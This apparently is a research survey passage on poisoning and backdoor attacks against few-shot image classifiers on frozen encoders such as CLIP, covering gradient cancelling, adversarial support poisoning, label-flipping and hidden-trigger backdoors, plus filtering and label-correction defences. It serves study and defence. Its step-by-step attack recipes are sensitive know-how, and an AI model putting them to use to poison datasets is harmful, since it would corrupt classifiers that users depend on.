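Whether a user notices poisoned pictures also depends on the user's expertise and the number of pictures. A birdwatcher can check 25 bird photographs one by one, but checking 50,000 this way is impractical. A user who needs a classifier for tissue samples may not be able to tell a wrong label from a right one. Small support sets give each poisoned picture more weight but also make it easier to inspect.

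### What the attack loses when images must look real

Lu and colleagues' attacks on linear probes show how much the allowed change to each example matters when the number of poisoned examples stays fixed. Their attacker had full knowledge of the training data, the encoder and the training procedure. Each poisoned image kept the label of the clean image it was made from.

The transfer experiment already mentioned used an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. The other version, called "same dataset", used CIFAR-10 both to pretrain the encoder without labels and to train the probe with labels, which gave 89.71% clean accuracy.

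Their main tool is gradient cancelling, an earlier attack that they adapted to frozen encoders. Training stops changing a probe's weights when the gradient is zero, which means that the pushes of all the training examples balance. The attacker first chooses bad weights ŵ by altering the clean probe's weights directly until it performs poorly. The next step is to find poisoned images whose total push at ŵ cancels that of the clean images:

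g_clean(ŵ) + g_poison(ŵ) = 0

where each g is the gradient of the training loss on that group of images. A linear probe's loss has no false minima, so if the sum is exactly zero, ŵ is a best fit to the mixture and ordinary training heads towards it. In practice the attacker makes the squared length of the sum as small as possible. This avoids the bilevel problem, since the attacker no longer has to retrain the probe after every adjustment to the poison.

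With 3% added poison and no limit on the images, gradient cancelling caused a drop of 29.54 points on the same dataset and 39.35 in transfer. But the pixel values were about 100 and 290 times as large as normal ones, respectively. Ordinary image files can't store such values, so someone who poisons a dataset by uploading pictures could not carry out this attack.

Lu and colleagues then clipped the images to the normal range and penalized the squared l2 distance from the original. The losses shrank to 2.50 and 4.40 points. Unlike a hard limit such as 8/255, a penalty still lets the attacker make a large change where the gain outweighs the penalty.

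Their feature-targeted attack recovers part of the loss by splitting the problem into three stages.

1. The attacker chooses bad weights for the probe, as before.
2. Gradient cancelling then produces poisoned embeddings instead of poisoned images. This is much easier. If the attacker could insert these embeddings directly, accuracy would drop by 36.61 points on the same dataset and 43.02 in transfer.
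3. The attacker looks for realistic images that have these embeddings.

Most of the damage disappears in the third stage, for which Lu and colleagues tried two methods. In decoder inversion, the attacker trains a second network to turn embeddings back into pictures. These pictures look fine, but their embeddings are far from the intended ones. In feature matching, the attacker takes each poisoned embedding as a target and starts from the clean image whose embedding is nearest to it. The attacker then adjusts that image by the rule used for feature collision, with a weight β on staying close to a real picture.

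| Attack | Points lost, same dataset | Points lost, transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cancelling, no limit on images | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient cancelling, images kept close to real ones | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Decoder inversion | 4.22 | 5.11 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25, abnormal images removed | – | 7.21 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.1 | about 12 | 33.45 |
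| Feature matching, β = 0.1, abnormal images removed | – | 6.65 |

The large losses in transfer are misleading because they come mostly from images with abnormally large pixel values. At β = 0.25, 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images had such values, and when Lu and colleagues removed them, the loss fell from 21.53 points to 7.21. Lowering β to 0.1 made the attack look stronger but produced more abnormal images, and the loss after removing them was slightly smaller than at β = 0.25. A simple automated check of pixel values therefore stops most of this attack.

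CLIP's image encoder gave nearly the same result. The unlimited attack caused a drop of 41.20 points, the constrained one 4.39, and feature matching 7.05 after abnormal images were removed. The damage was greater on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images that look nothing like the encoder's ImageNet training data. Adding 150 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones caused a drop of 15.33 points there, even after abnormal images were removed. Tasks far from the pretraining data may be easier to poison, although this dataset also differs from the others in size and has only two classes.

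Adding more poisoned images partly compensates for a limit on how far each one may be changed. When Lu and colleagues added as many poisoned images as there were clean ones, constrained gradient cancelling caused a drop of 16.98 points in transfer instead of 4.40. That is still less than half the drop caused by 3% poisoning without the constraint.

These accuracy losses do not carry over directly to a support set of 25 examples. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 clean images per class to outweigh the poison, and the attacker had to lower accuracy on the whole test set, which is harder than changing one prediction. The obstacle in the third stage should remain, though, because it comes from the encoder. An attacker may know exactly which embedding would do the damage but fail to find a realistic image that produces it.

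### Altering every image slightly

Unlearnable examples change every training image slightly. In earlier results that Lu and colleagues cite, this attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 95% to under 20% when the victim trained a whole network from scratch. When Lu and colleagues started from a pretrained encoder and trained all its weights, accuracy fell by 26.43 points on the same dataset and 29.04 in transfer. With the encoder frozen, it fell by only 7.55 and 7.88 points.

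A likely reason is that the probe can use only the features the encoder already extracts, and pretraining did not train the encoder to detect that particular noise. A photographer who adds such noise to protect her pictures gets much less protection against a linear probe than against training from scratch. Altering all 50,000 images did about as much harm as adding 1,500 feature-matched ones.

### Wrong labels, by accident and by design

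Recent work on few-shot CLIP adaptation has tested wrong labels at rates from 12.5% to 75%, but it simulates careless labelling, not an attack. Researchers use two patterns of error. With symmetric noise, each label flips with probability η, and every other class is equally likely to replace it. With asymmetric noise, the probability is the same but each class has one fixed replacement, so every flipped heron might become an egret and every flipped egret a stork.

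*TecoPrompt* (Shao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compares both patterns on tasks with 16 images per class. The table gives the accuracy of the prompt-learning method CoOp on OxfordPets, which has 37 breeds of cat and dog.

| Labels flipped | Random replacement | Fixed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| 50% | 47.0% | 38.7% |
| 75% | 24.6% | 14.9% |

The pattern of wrong labels hardly matters when they are rare. At a 50% error rate, about eight of a breed's 16 images have wrong labels. Random replacement spreads those eight over 36 other breeds, so none gets more than one or two. Fixed replacement puts all eight under one breed, which then has as many wrong images as correct ones. On Flowers102, a dataset of flower species, the gap at 50% was much wider, with 70.1% for random replacement and 42.6% for fixed.

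Niu and Xue (2026), in *Noise-Aware Few-Shot Learning through Bi-directional Multi-View Prompt Alignment*, give the same CoOp figures for OxfordPets, but these evidently come from the same earlier experiments and so aren't a second test. They also report results on real labelling mistakes, using food photographs with labels from the web. With four images per class, their method reached 76.10%, and NLPrompt, an older method for noisy labels, reached 70.57%. With 32 images per class, the two were almost level at 77.03% and 76.87%, so careful handling of wrong labels evidently matters most when examples are scarce.

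Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision–Language Models*, explain why pretraining makes CoOp more vulnerable to wrong labels, even though CLIP often gives those labels a low probability. Under cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each class score is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose CLIP gives a heron photograph probabilities of 0.98 for heron, 0.01 for egret and 0.01 for stork. The absolute differences add up to 0.04 with the right label and 1.98 with the label "egret", so the wrong label produces a gradient about 50 times as large.

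One study tested CoOp on full training sets instead of a few shots. With 40% of labels flipped, CoOp's average accuracy over nine datasets was 78.09% under random replacement and 54.80% under fixed replacement. Changing the loss so that an example has almost no effect when CLIP confidently predicts a different label raised these averages to 81.10% and 79.25%.

Shao and colleagues correct the labels instead. Their method replaces a label when CLIP's embeddings consistently match one other class, with high confidence, over eight rounds of training. On OxfordPets with half the labels wrong, it changed 234 labels, 222 of them correctly, and made six correct labels wrong. Accuracy at that noise level was 85.1% for random replacement and 84.3% for fixed replacement. The same check might catch a feature collision, because an egret picture with a heron's embedding would not match its label. But Shao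 and colleagues tested only accidental errors, and an attacker who knew about the check could try to stay below its confidence threshold.

An attacker would choose which labels to change as well as what to change them to. Suppose the attacker swaps the labels of three herons and three egrets in the birdwatcher's set. Only six of the 25 labels are wrong, and each species still has five pictures, but three of the five pictures under each of these two labels now show the other species. If photographs of a species have similar embeddings, each of the two prototypes now lies closer to the other species, and the classifier gets nearly every heron and egret wrong. That is about 40% of her test photographs if the five species are equally common.

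Six random errors would do much less damage, because the correct species would usually still be the most common one under each name. Tests with random noise are therefore weak evidence of how well a method would withstand errors chosen by an attacker. Fixed replacement is closer to an attack because its errors reinforce each other, but the pictures that get the wrong label are still picked at random. The birdwatcher would probably spot six wrong labels among 25 pictures, so this attack is more plausible for tasks where the user can't check the labels by eye.

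### The main threat models compared

The table lists the attacker's budget in each of the main papers, alongside the paper's other assumptions. For Wang and colleagues and Lai and colleagues, it describes the attacker they prove a guarantee against. They have good reason to make that attacker as strong as possible, while a paper that presents an attack is more convincing if the attack succeeds with a smaller budget and weaker assumptions.

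| Work | Goal | Examples controlled | Change to each | Attacker's knowledge | Point of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, last layer only | targeted | one, added to 1,800 | penalty on visible change; label kept | encoder and target photograph | labelled training data |
| Oldewage and colleagues | indiscriminate | 20% to 100% of the support set, replaced | l-infinity, 0.05 to 1.0 on a scale from −1 to 1; label kept | full for the surrogate, which in some tests is the victim's model | support set |
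| Lu and colleagues, gradient cancelling and feature matching | indiscriminate | 3% to 100% of the clean data, added | none, or a penalty on l2 distance; label kept | full | labelled training data |
| Lu and colleagues, unlearnable examples | indiscriminate | all | slight noise; label kept | full | labelled training data |
| Jian and Yang | targeted, at a group of images | 2% of the data in one test, added | l-infinity, 8/255; answers kept | gradients of a model | fine-tuning data |
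| Liu and colleagues | backdoor | every support image | small changes that hide the trigger; label kept | encoder | support set and test inputs |
| Bai and colleagues | backdoor | none of the victim's; 16 images per class of the attacker's own | trigger on test inputs | CLIP's weights | supplied prompt and test inputs |
| Wang and colleagues | any wrong prediction on a test input | T in all, or T per class, replaced | no limit on input or label | full | support set |
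| Lai and colleagues | one wrong prediction, or as many as possible | T in all, replaced | no limit on input or label; in one variant, l2 of 0.1 | full | support set |

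## What the attacker knows about the model and the data

In the birdwatcher's example, the attacker altered an egret picture so that it had the same embedding as one particular heron photograph. The attacker needed the encoder and that photograph, but not the birdwatcher's other 24 pictures or her method of building a classifier. Other attacks need more, and the terms "white-box" and "black-box" don't specify which parts of a task the attacker knows, so listing the parts separately is clearer.

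### Four things an attacker may know

- The encoder: its architecture and its weights.
- The adaptation rule: whether the user computes prototypes, trains a linear probe or does something else, and with what settings.
- The other support examples, meaning those the attacker doesn't control.
- The test inputs, or at least what kind of images they will be.

The encoder, the adaptation rule and the support set together determine the adapted model. A white-box attacker knows all three, a grey-box attacker knows only some of them, and a black-box attacker knows none of them and sees only the model's outputs. Even a white-box attacker may not know which inputs the model will be asked to classify.

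Papers use terms like "black box" loosely. Zhu and colleagues, who devised Convex Polytope, call the victim models black boxes, although their attacker doesn't even see the models' outputs. Such an attacker has to craft the poison on a surrogate model and rely on it to transfer, that is, to work on the victim's model too.

| Work | Encoder | Adaptation rule | Other support examples | Test inputs |
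|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues; Lai and colleagues | known | known | known | known |
| Lu and colleagues | known | known | known | similar images |
| Oldewage and colleagues, white-box test | known | known | known | similar images |
| Oldewage and colleagues, transfer tests | a similar one | known | known | similar images |
| *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* | known | known | known | unknown |
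| Shafahi and colleagues | known | known | unknown | the target photograph |

### Is it fair to assume full knowledge?

The attacker usually knows the victim's encoder. Many users rely on a few public models such as CLIP and DINOv2, and adaptation with prototypes or a linear probe leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. The attacker can therefore download the same model and compute the same embeddings as the victim. This isn't possible when the victim trains a network from scratch, because its weights depend on the training data and on random choices during training. Methods like ProLIP, which change part of the encoder, remove some of the attacker's advantage.

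Exceptions include the few-shot text classifiers that Wang and colleagues built on embeddings from Google's PaLM-2 and from OpenAI. Both companies supply embeddings through an online interface, which returns a vector for each text without giving access to the encoder's weights. An attacker can request the same vectors but can't compute gradients through the encoder, so they must search by trial and error or use a surrogate model.

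The adaptation rule is harder to find out, but there are few candidates. Prototypes have no settings to guess, and many people train linear probes with a software library's standard solver. A wrong guess can still ruin an attack, as the example with embeddings on a line showed.

An attacker is least likely to know the other support examples. The birdwatcher doesn't publish her 25 pictures, and an attacker who has put one altered egret picture online can't see which others she picked. Shafahi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data.

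How much this limits the attacker depends on the attack. In the birdwatcher's prototype classifier, a picture that collides with the test input contributes the highest possible similarity, 1, whatever the other pictures look like. The attacker can therefore choose the best poison without seeing the others, but can't tell whether it will be enough. The poison raised the egret average to 0.802, just above the heron average of 0.80, with the four unaltered egret pictures averaging about 0.75. If those four had averaged 0.74, the egret average would have been only 0.792 and the attack would have failed. An attacker could estimate such averages from other egret photographs, and alter a second picture to be safe.

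Wang et al. and Lai et al. assume that the attacker has full knowledge. This assumption strengthens their guarantees, but it is not evidence of how often real attackers know so much.

### Adversarial support poisoning

Oldewage and colleagues designed an attack for someone who knows nearly everything. They call it adversarial support poisoning, or ASP, and its goal is indiscriminate. Write g for the adaptation rule, which turns a support set into the settings of a classifier, and f for the classifier that uses those settings. The attacker looks for changes δ to the support images that

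maximise L(f(x\*, g(x + δ, y)), y\*)

while no pixel value changes by more than ε. Here x and y are the support images and their labels, and x\* and y\* are the images and labels of a "seed query set". These are labelled images of the same classes that stand in for the test inputs the attacker hasn't seen. Unlike feature collision, ASP tackles the bilevel problem directly, with the victim's adaptation rule inside the loss.

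1. The attacker adds random noise of up to ε to each support image under the attacker's control.
2. Running the adaptation rule on the resulting support set gives a classifier, whose loss the attacker measures on the seed query set.
3. The attacker back-propagates this loss. Back-propagation is the usual way of working out how each weight of a network affects its loss. Here the calculation runs back through the classifier and then through the adaptation rule, until it reaches the pixels of the poisoned images.
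4. Every pixel value moves by a small fixed step γ in whichever direction raises the loss.
5. Any value that is now more than ε from its original, or outside the range of a valid image, goes back to the nearest permitted value. This step is the "projection" in projected gradient descent, the standard name for the method (although here the loss goes up).
6. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 5, in the main test 100 times.

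In that test ε was 0.05 and γ was 0.0015, so a hundred steps could move a value by 0.15, enough to cross the whole 0.1-wide permitted band.

Oldewage and colleagues describe the poisoned images as "colluding". For plain prototypes on a frozen encoder, the chain rule shows what this amounts to:

∂L/∂x_i = (1/K) · ∂L/∂p_c · ∂f_i/∂x_i

The left side is the effect of image i's pixels on the loss. The last factor is the effect of those pixels on the image's embedding, and the middle factor is the effect of the class prototype on the loss. Since the middle factor is the same for every image in the class, the attacker tries to push all the poisoned embeddings of a class in the same direction, so that the pushes add up in the average.

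### The test with full knowledge

The victim in the main experiment was Simple CNAPS, a meta-learner with a small ResNet-18 image encoder and a prototype classifier. Unlike CLIP with prototypes, it has a second network that takes the support set as input and produces numbers that scale and shift the signals inside the encoder (a technique called FiLM), so poison in the support set can alter the embeddings of clean images too. Oldewage and colleagues report similar outcomes for prototypical networks, which lack this mechanism, and for two other meta-learners.

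The tasks came from Meta-Dataset and some additional datasets. Meta-Dataset is a benchmark that combines ten image collections and varies the number of classes and examples from task to task. The attacker altered 20% of the examples in every class. To check that the damage wasn't confined to the seed queries, the researchers evaluated each poisoned support set on up to 50 other query sets that shared no images with the seed set.

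For comparison, the paper also tests a "swap" attack. The attacker first adapts the model to the clean support set, then alters each query image separately so that the adapted model misclassifies it. The results are ordinary adversarial images, like those used for evasion, and the attacker puts them into the support set with their correct labels. This is a little like feature collision aimed at a whole class. An egret image that the model classifies as a heron presumably has a heron-like embedding, which is then included in the egret average. The swap attack takes less computation because the gradient never has to pass through the adaptation rule.

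| Tasks from | Clean accuracy | ASP, seed queries | ASP, unseen queries | Swap, unseen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 41.3% | 57.7% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 78.7% |
| Traffic signs | 35.2% | 4.1% | 12.3% | 24.8% |
| MSCOCO (everyday objects) | 44.1% | 2.9% | 10.8% | 29.2% |
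| MNIST (digits) | 90.3% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 1.6% | 13.5% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 25.0% |

Averaged over the ten rows, ASP lowered accuracy on unseen queries from 65.3% to 21.3%, and the swap attack lowered it to 51.2%. ASP's drop was about ten points smaller on unseen queries than on the seed queries, so it partly overfits to the seed set, but most of the effect carries over. The two collections of line drawings, Quick Draw and MNIST, were the most robust. Their classes may lie further apart in the embedding space, though the paper doesn't investigate this.

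This effect is far larger than the one Lu and colleagues achieved with realistic images on CIFAR-10, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to compare closely.

### A slightly different encoder

Adversarial images crafted to evade one model often work on others, so one might expect ASP to transfer too. A test of this used two ResNet-18 encoders, A and B, trained on the same data under similar conditions, with the scaling and shifting mechanism switched on and off. The victim used the same kind of prototype classifier throughout.

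The clearest results are those on ImageNet tasks, where the surrogate was encoder A with the mechanism off.

| Limit ε | Model | Clean accuracy | ASP | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | encoder A, off (surrogate) | 54.1% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| 0.1 | encoder A, on | 58.1% | 46.2% | 41.1% |
| 0.1 | encoder B, off | 45.7% | 41.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.3 | encoder A, off (surrogate) | 52.1% | 20.1% | 46.3% |
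| 0.3 | encoder A, on | 55.8% | 31.5% | 28.7% |
| 0.3 | encoder B, off | 43.6% | 36.1% | 32.2% |

On its own surrogate at ε = 0.1, ASP caused a loss of 38 points, compared with 3 for the swap attack. On encoder B, ASP caused a loss of only 4 points, compared with 10 for the swap attack. Neither the surrogate nor encoder B used the scaling mechanism here, so it can't explain why the ASP poison failed to transfer. The cause must be a difference in how the encoders turn small pixel changes into embeddings. The swap attack also did more harm to the other models than to the one it was made for. The paper doesn't explain this, so it would be a mistake to rely on the exact size of the swap attack's lead.

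The CIFAR-100 results are less informative, because the attacker's budget was so large that the swap attack was nearly as effective as ASP even on the surrogate. With ε = 0.3 and half the support set poisoned, ASP lowered accuracy on its surrogate from 54.5% to 3.6%, and the swap attack lowered it to 6.6%. On encoder B, ASP lowered accuracy from 40.1% to 28.9%, and the swap attack lowered it to 29.9%. When every support image was poisoned, accuracy on encoder B fell to 10.2% with ASP and 9.0% with the swap attack. An attacker without the victim's encoder can thus still do harm, but has to control much of the support set.

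Oldewage and colleagues conclude that poor transfer between models keeps ASP from being used in real life, since attackers rarely have access to the victim's model. This conclusion is reasonable for a meta-learner that a company trained for itself. It is much less reassuring for someone who uses CLIP's published weights, because the attacker can craft the poison on the same encoder and doesn't need it to transfer.

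### Four attempts to improve transfer

The researchers suspected that ASP fails either because it overfits to the surrogate or because the two models have different class boundaries, and they tried four remedies.

In relabelling, the attacker has the victim's model classify the support images and trains the surrogate on those predictions instead of the true labels, so that the surrogate's decision boundaries come closer to the victim's. This was the only remedy that helped much. On encoder B, the loss from ASP grew from 11.2 points to 24.7. But the attacker must be able to query a version of the victim's model that has already adapted to the same classes, which would not be possible if, for example, the victim were a birdwatcher running a classifier on her own laptop.

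A hot start devotes half of the steps to ordinary adversarial images and the other half to ASP, and aims to produce poison that transfers as well as the swap attack does. It made ASP slightly weaker in all six ImageNet comparisons. On encoder B at ε = 0.1, for instance, accuracy was 43.1% with the hot start and 41.8% without.

While crafting the poison, the attacker can shuffle different clean images in and out of the support set so that the poison depends less on which ones accompany it. With half of the set poisoned, the loss on encoder B was 11.3 points, about the same as without shuffling. With 20% poisoned and more clean images to shuffle, the loss was only 3.4 points.

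Dropout randomly disables or disturbs parts of the surrogate's scaling mechanism during crafting to guard against overfitting. Three versions gave losses of 11.8 to 12.6 points, barely more than the original 11.2.

| Remedy, tested on encoder B | Clean accuracy | ASP | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| relabelling | 43.9% | 19.2% | 21.4% |
| shuffling, half poisoned | 41.3% | 30.0% | 31.0% |
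| dropout, layer by layer | 38.3% | 26.5% | 30.5% |

The paper says ASP never became significantly better than the swap attack, but its 95% confidence intervals suggest a small advantage in some settings. With relabelling and with two of the dropout versions, ASP is ahead by 2 to 4 points and the intervals for the two attacks just fail to overlap. Even so, such a small gain hardly justifies the extra computation.

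### Attacks without test images or gradients

MetaAttacker, an earlier attack from *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, doesn't need the labelled images that ASP uses for its seed query set. Its attacker knows the model and the adaptation process but has no test images, so it uses the clean support images as a substitute and poisons the support set to make the adapted classifier misclassify them. A greedy search picks which images to alter, adding whichever one raises the loss most.

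The main victim model was MAML, a meta-learning method that finds starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary training fit a new task. On 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, with a limit of 8/255 and ten training steps, accuracy fell as follows.

| Images altered, out of 25 | MetaAttacker | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 56.6% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 51.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 40.6% | 65.7% |
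| 10 | 22.8% | 65.4% |

Altering one image in 25 lowered the victim's accuracy by ten points, so the loss on the support set is a useful guide even for an attacker without test images. MAML was more vulnerable when it took only one training step. In that case, a single altered image lowered its accuracy from 63.3% to 48.2%. We can't tell from these results how much more a seed query set would have helped the attacker, because nobody ran both attacks on the same model with the same budget.

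An attacker with black-box access can also do damage without altering any image. In *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) searched for the worst possible support set among 400 ordinary, correctly labelled photographs per class. For one support position at a time, their search tries every candidate image and keeps the one that gives the lowest accuracy on a set of labelled test images, so it needs only accuracy scores, not gradients. For prototypical networks on 5-way tasks from CIFAR-FS, where guessing gives 20%, random support sets of five images per class gave 80.1% accuracy and the worst ones found gave 18.3%. With ten images per class, the figures were 83.0% and 27.3%.

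The search requires a great deal of access. In a 5-shot task, it makes three passes over 25 positions and tries nearly 400 candidates at each, for a total of almost 30,000 trial adaptations. The attacker also chooses the entire support set. The attack would be practical for someone who controls a whole image collection and can test the victim's learner at will.

In one five-class task, a linear classifier trained on all 400 images per class reached 94.3% accuracy, while the worst choice of one image per class gave 2.9%. The classes were easy to separate, but they were too close together relative to their spread for one image per class to reliably mark the right boundaries. Agarwal and colleagues trained meta-learners on such worst-case support sets. For one meta-learner, this raised worst-case accuracy from 9.7% to 93.5% on the training classes, but accuracy on new classes stayed at about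 5%.

### Filtering the support set

Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, proposed a way to detect poisoned support images. Their attacker has white-box access and alters all five images of one class so that the model no longer recognises that class. While crafting these images, the attacker repeatedly draws new random classes and examples to accompany them, and the finished images also work in tasks with other classes. This is some evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know the support images of the other classes.

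Poisoned images resemble each other more than clean ones do, so checking whether the five images are alike does not reveal the poison. When an image was held out from its class, prototypical networks on miniImageNet assigned it to that class 67.9% of the time if the image and class were clean and 99.9% of the time if they were poisoned. This fits the formula for ASP, since pushing all the embeddings of a class in the same direction leaves them close together.

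The defence exploits the fact that this closeness depends on fine noise.

1. Take the five images with one label and set one aside at random.
2. Classify that image, using the remaining four as the support examples of the class, and record its score for each class.
3. Pass the four images through a filter that removes fine detail, and classify the fifth image again.
4. Add up the absolute changes in the scores. If the sum is above a threshold, flag the class as poisoned.

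The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds an image, trained to preserve the embeddings of clean images. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a poisoned set gets a higher score than a clean one (0.5 is guessing). Against projected gradient descent with a limit of 12/255, the AUROC was at least 0.997 for three few-shot classifiers on two datasets. Against a second attack, which keeps the l2 length of the change small, it ranged from 0.942 to 0.999. A simple median filter was nearly as good, but reducing the number of colour levels was unreliable.

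Detection was worse when the attacker altered only one of the five images. In a fifth of cases, that image is the one set aside, so the filter never checks it. Tan and colleagues suggest averaging over several splits, and point out that an attack with one image also does less damage.

The larger weakness is that the attacker in these tests didn't know about the filter. An attacker who did could include the autoencoder in the loss, just as ASP includes the adaptation rule, and search for changes that still work after filtering. The defence is also designed to detect fragile noise, so there is little reason to expect it to catch wrong labels or the unaltered photographs that Agarwal and colleagues found.

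### What is known about CLIP and DINOv2

There is little evidence on whether poisoning attacks transfer between current encoders. Wang and colleagues crafted their attacks on CLIP and DINOv2 with the victim's own encoder, so their results don't show whether poison made for one would work on the other.

In a newer, related test, *TraceGuard* (2026) took two attacks that other researchers had built for image-only models, paired the poisoned images with text made from class names, and trained an image–text model on the pairs. PoisonedEncoder remained active, but CorruptEncoder did not. Because the poison was in the model's own training data, the result is weak evidence about attacks on a frozen encoder with 25 support images.

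Targeted attacks may transfer better than adversarial support poisoning (ASP), because the polytope attacks of Zhu and colleagues and Aghakhani and colleagues tolerate some differences between encoders. ASP isn't designed to tolerate them, and Oldewage and colleagues optimised its images against one surrogate encoder at a time. An attacker who optimised the same images against several public encoders at once might get them to transfer better.

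There also seems to be no published test of ASP on a frozen CLIP encoder, or of an attacker who knows the encoder but has never seen the other support images of the poisoned class. The shuffling experiment comes closest, but its attacker shuffled the victim's own clean images. The second missing test would be more informative for users of public encoders, because it matches what an attacker who plants a picture online would know.

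## Hiding a backdoor in a handful of training images

Liu and colleagues found that six well-known backdoor attacks do poorly when the victim adapts a model with only 25 labelled images. They then designed the Few-shot Learning Backdoor Attack (FLBA), which succeeded far more often. However, the FLBA attacker alters all 25 images and knows the victim's encoder.

### Why standard backdoors do badly

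BadNets, the simplest of the six, pastes a small patch on a few images and changes their labels to the class the attacker wants. The birdwatcher would get a photo of a heron with a coloured square in one corner and the label "egret", and training should teach her classifier to label images with that square as egrets.

However, the square hardly changes the embedding, so the classifier has to give different labels to two nearly identical points, a plain heron and a heron with a square. Thousands of examples might reveal the small difference that all the patched images share, but 25 seldom do. Liu and colleagues found that the classifier overfits to either the birds or the square. If the attacker alters few images, the classifier learns the birds and ignores the square, but if the attacker alters many, it starts to respond to the square and classifies birds less accurately. Clean-label attackers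 have even fewer images to alter, because they usually alter only images of the target class, and there are just five.

*Let's Focus* (2024), a paper on backdoors in federated transfer learning, gives a similar explanation. A frozen encoder picks up only features it has already learned, so the classifier keeps relying on the original object instead of an unfamiliar trigger.

Earlier results suggested that backdoors need many examples. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tested an existing clean-label attack by poisoning 30% of the target class. The attack succeeded on 78.2% of triggered images from CIFAR-10 but only 43.7% from CIFAR-100, which spreads the same number of images over ten times as many classes. On a video dataset with 101 classes, it succeeded 1.1% of the time.

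Standard backdoors are also easy to spot in a small set. Altering one image per class poisons 20% of a 5-shot support set, while attacks on large datasets usually poison less than 10%. A wolf labelled "bowl" stands out among 25 pictures, and so does a repeated patch. Users can also automate the inspection. The defence in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) compares labels with CLIP's predictions, and a large mismatch often indicates a wrong label.

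But standard backdoors don't always fail. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on four medical models built like CLIP. The encoders are frozen, and prompts are learned from 32 images per class, with 5% of them poisoned, or only one or two per class. The BadNets figures come from Hanif and colleagues' 2024 paper on BAPLe. On BioMedCLIP, BadNets succeeded on 94% to 100% of triggered chest X-rays in three datasets, with no loss of clean accuracy. On MedCLIP, it succeeded on only 28% to 51% in the same datasets. On QuiltNet, a model for tissue images, it succeeded on 15% in one dataset and 76% in another. The outcome evidently depends a great deal on the encoder and the task.

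### How FLBA hides the trigger

FLBA builds on the attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019), a feature collision with a patched image. The attacker alters an egret picture until its embedding is close to that of a heron picture with the patch added. The altered picture still looks like an egret and is correctly labeled, and the patch never appears in the training data.

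Saha and colleagues added 100 such pictures to 800 clean ones of the target class, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 levels out of 255. They used many poisoned pictures because one may not cover the variety of images that could carry the patch. They drew the patch at random, whereas Liu and colleagues optimise it and alter images from the other classes as well as the target class.

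Below, x ⊕ t is image x with patch t pasted over a small square, f maps an image to its embedding, and d is cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity).

1. The attacker looks for the patch that moves embeddings as far as possible from where they were. That means choosing t to maximise the sum of d(f(x), f(x ⊕ t)) over the support images or any other set of images.
2. For each image of the target class, the attacker looks for a faint change δ that pulls the embedding towards that of the patched version. The change minimises d(f(x + δ), f(x ⊕ t)) + λ₁ · d(f(x + δ), f(x)).
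3. For each image of the other classes, the attacker looks for a change that pushes the embedding away from the patched version. This one maximises d(f(x + δ), f(x ⊕ t)) − λ₂ · d(f(x + δ), f(x)).
4. No pixel value may change by more than 8/255, and all labels stay as they are.
5. The victim adapts the model on the altered support set.
6. At test time, the attacker pastes the patch on an image, and the classifier should assign it to the target class.

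The terms with λ₁ and λ₂ keep each embedding near its original position, which protects clean accuracy. With embeddings of length 1, the expression in step 2 is smallest when the new embedding points in the direction of f(x ⊕ t) + λ₁f(x), and the expression in step 3 is largest when it points in the direction of λ₂f(x) − f(x ⊕ t). The attacker therefore moves the embedding of every egret picture toward the trigger's direction and that of every other picture away from it, as far as the limit of 8/255 allows. The classifier then learns to associate this direction with "egret", and adding the patch to a picture moves its embedding far in that direction.

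Smaller values of λ₁ and λ₂ allow a stronger backdoor but reduce clean accuracy. With λ₂ at 1.5, lowering λ₁ from 2.5 to 1.0 raised the success rate from 84.8% to 94.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 65.6% to 63.1%.

### The main comparison

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on miniImageNet, using 84 × 84 pixel images and a small image encoder, ResNet12. They tested MAML, prototypical networks and Baseline++, which trains a new classification layer on a pretrained encoder. The attacker had the same pretrained model as the victim. The table gives attack success rate, then clean accuracy, both in percent.

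| Attack | What it does to the images | Labels | Baseline++ | MAML | Prototypical network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | correct | 19.2 / 71.4 | 18.1 / 65.2 | 17.3 / 69.9 |
| BadNets | pastes a patch | some wrong | 36.2 / 64.4 | 50.4 / 53.6 | 20.6 / 49.9 |
| Blended | mixes in a faint pattern | some wrong | 52.3 / 62.9 | 65.6 / 54.3 | 21.1 / 50.5 |
| Refool | adds a reflection | some wrong | 69.8 / 65.3 | 50.4 / 54.1 | 17.1 / 51.1 |
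| WaNet | warps the image slightly | some wrong | 59.7 / 46.2 | 44.0 / 54.0 | 20.7 / 26.3 |
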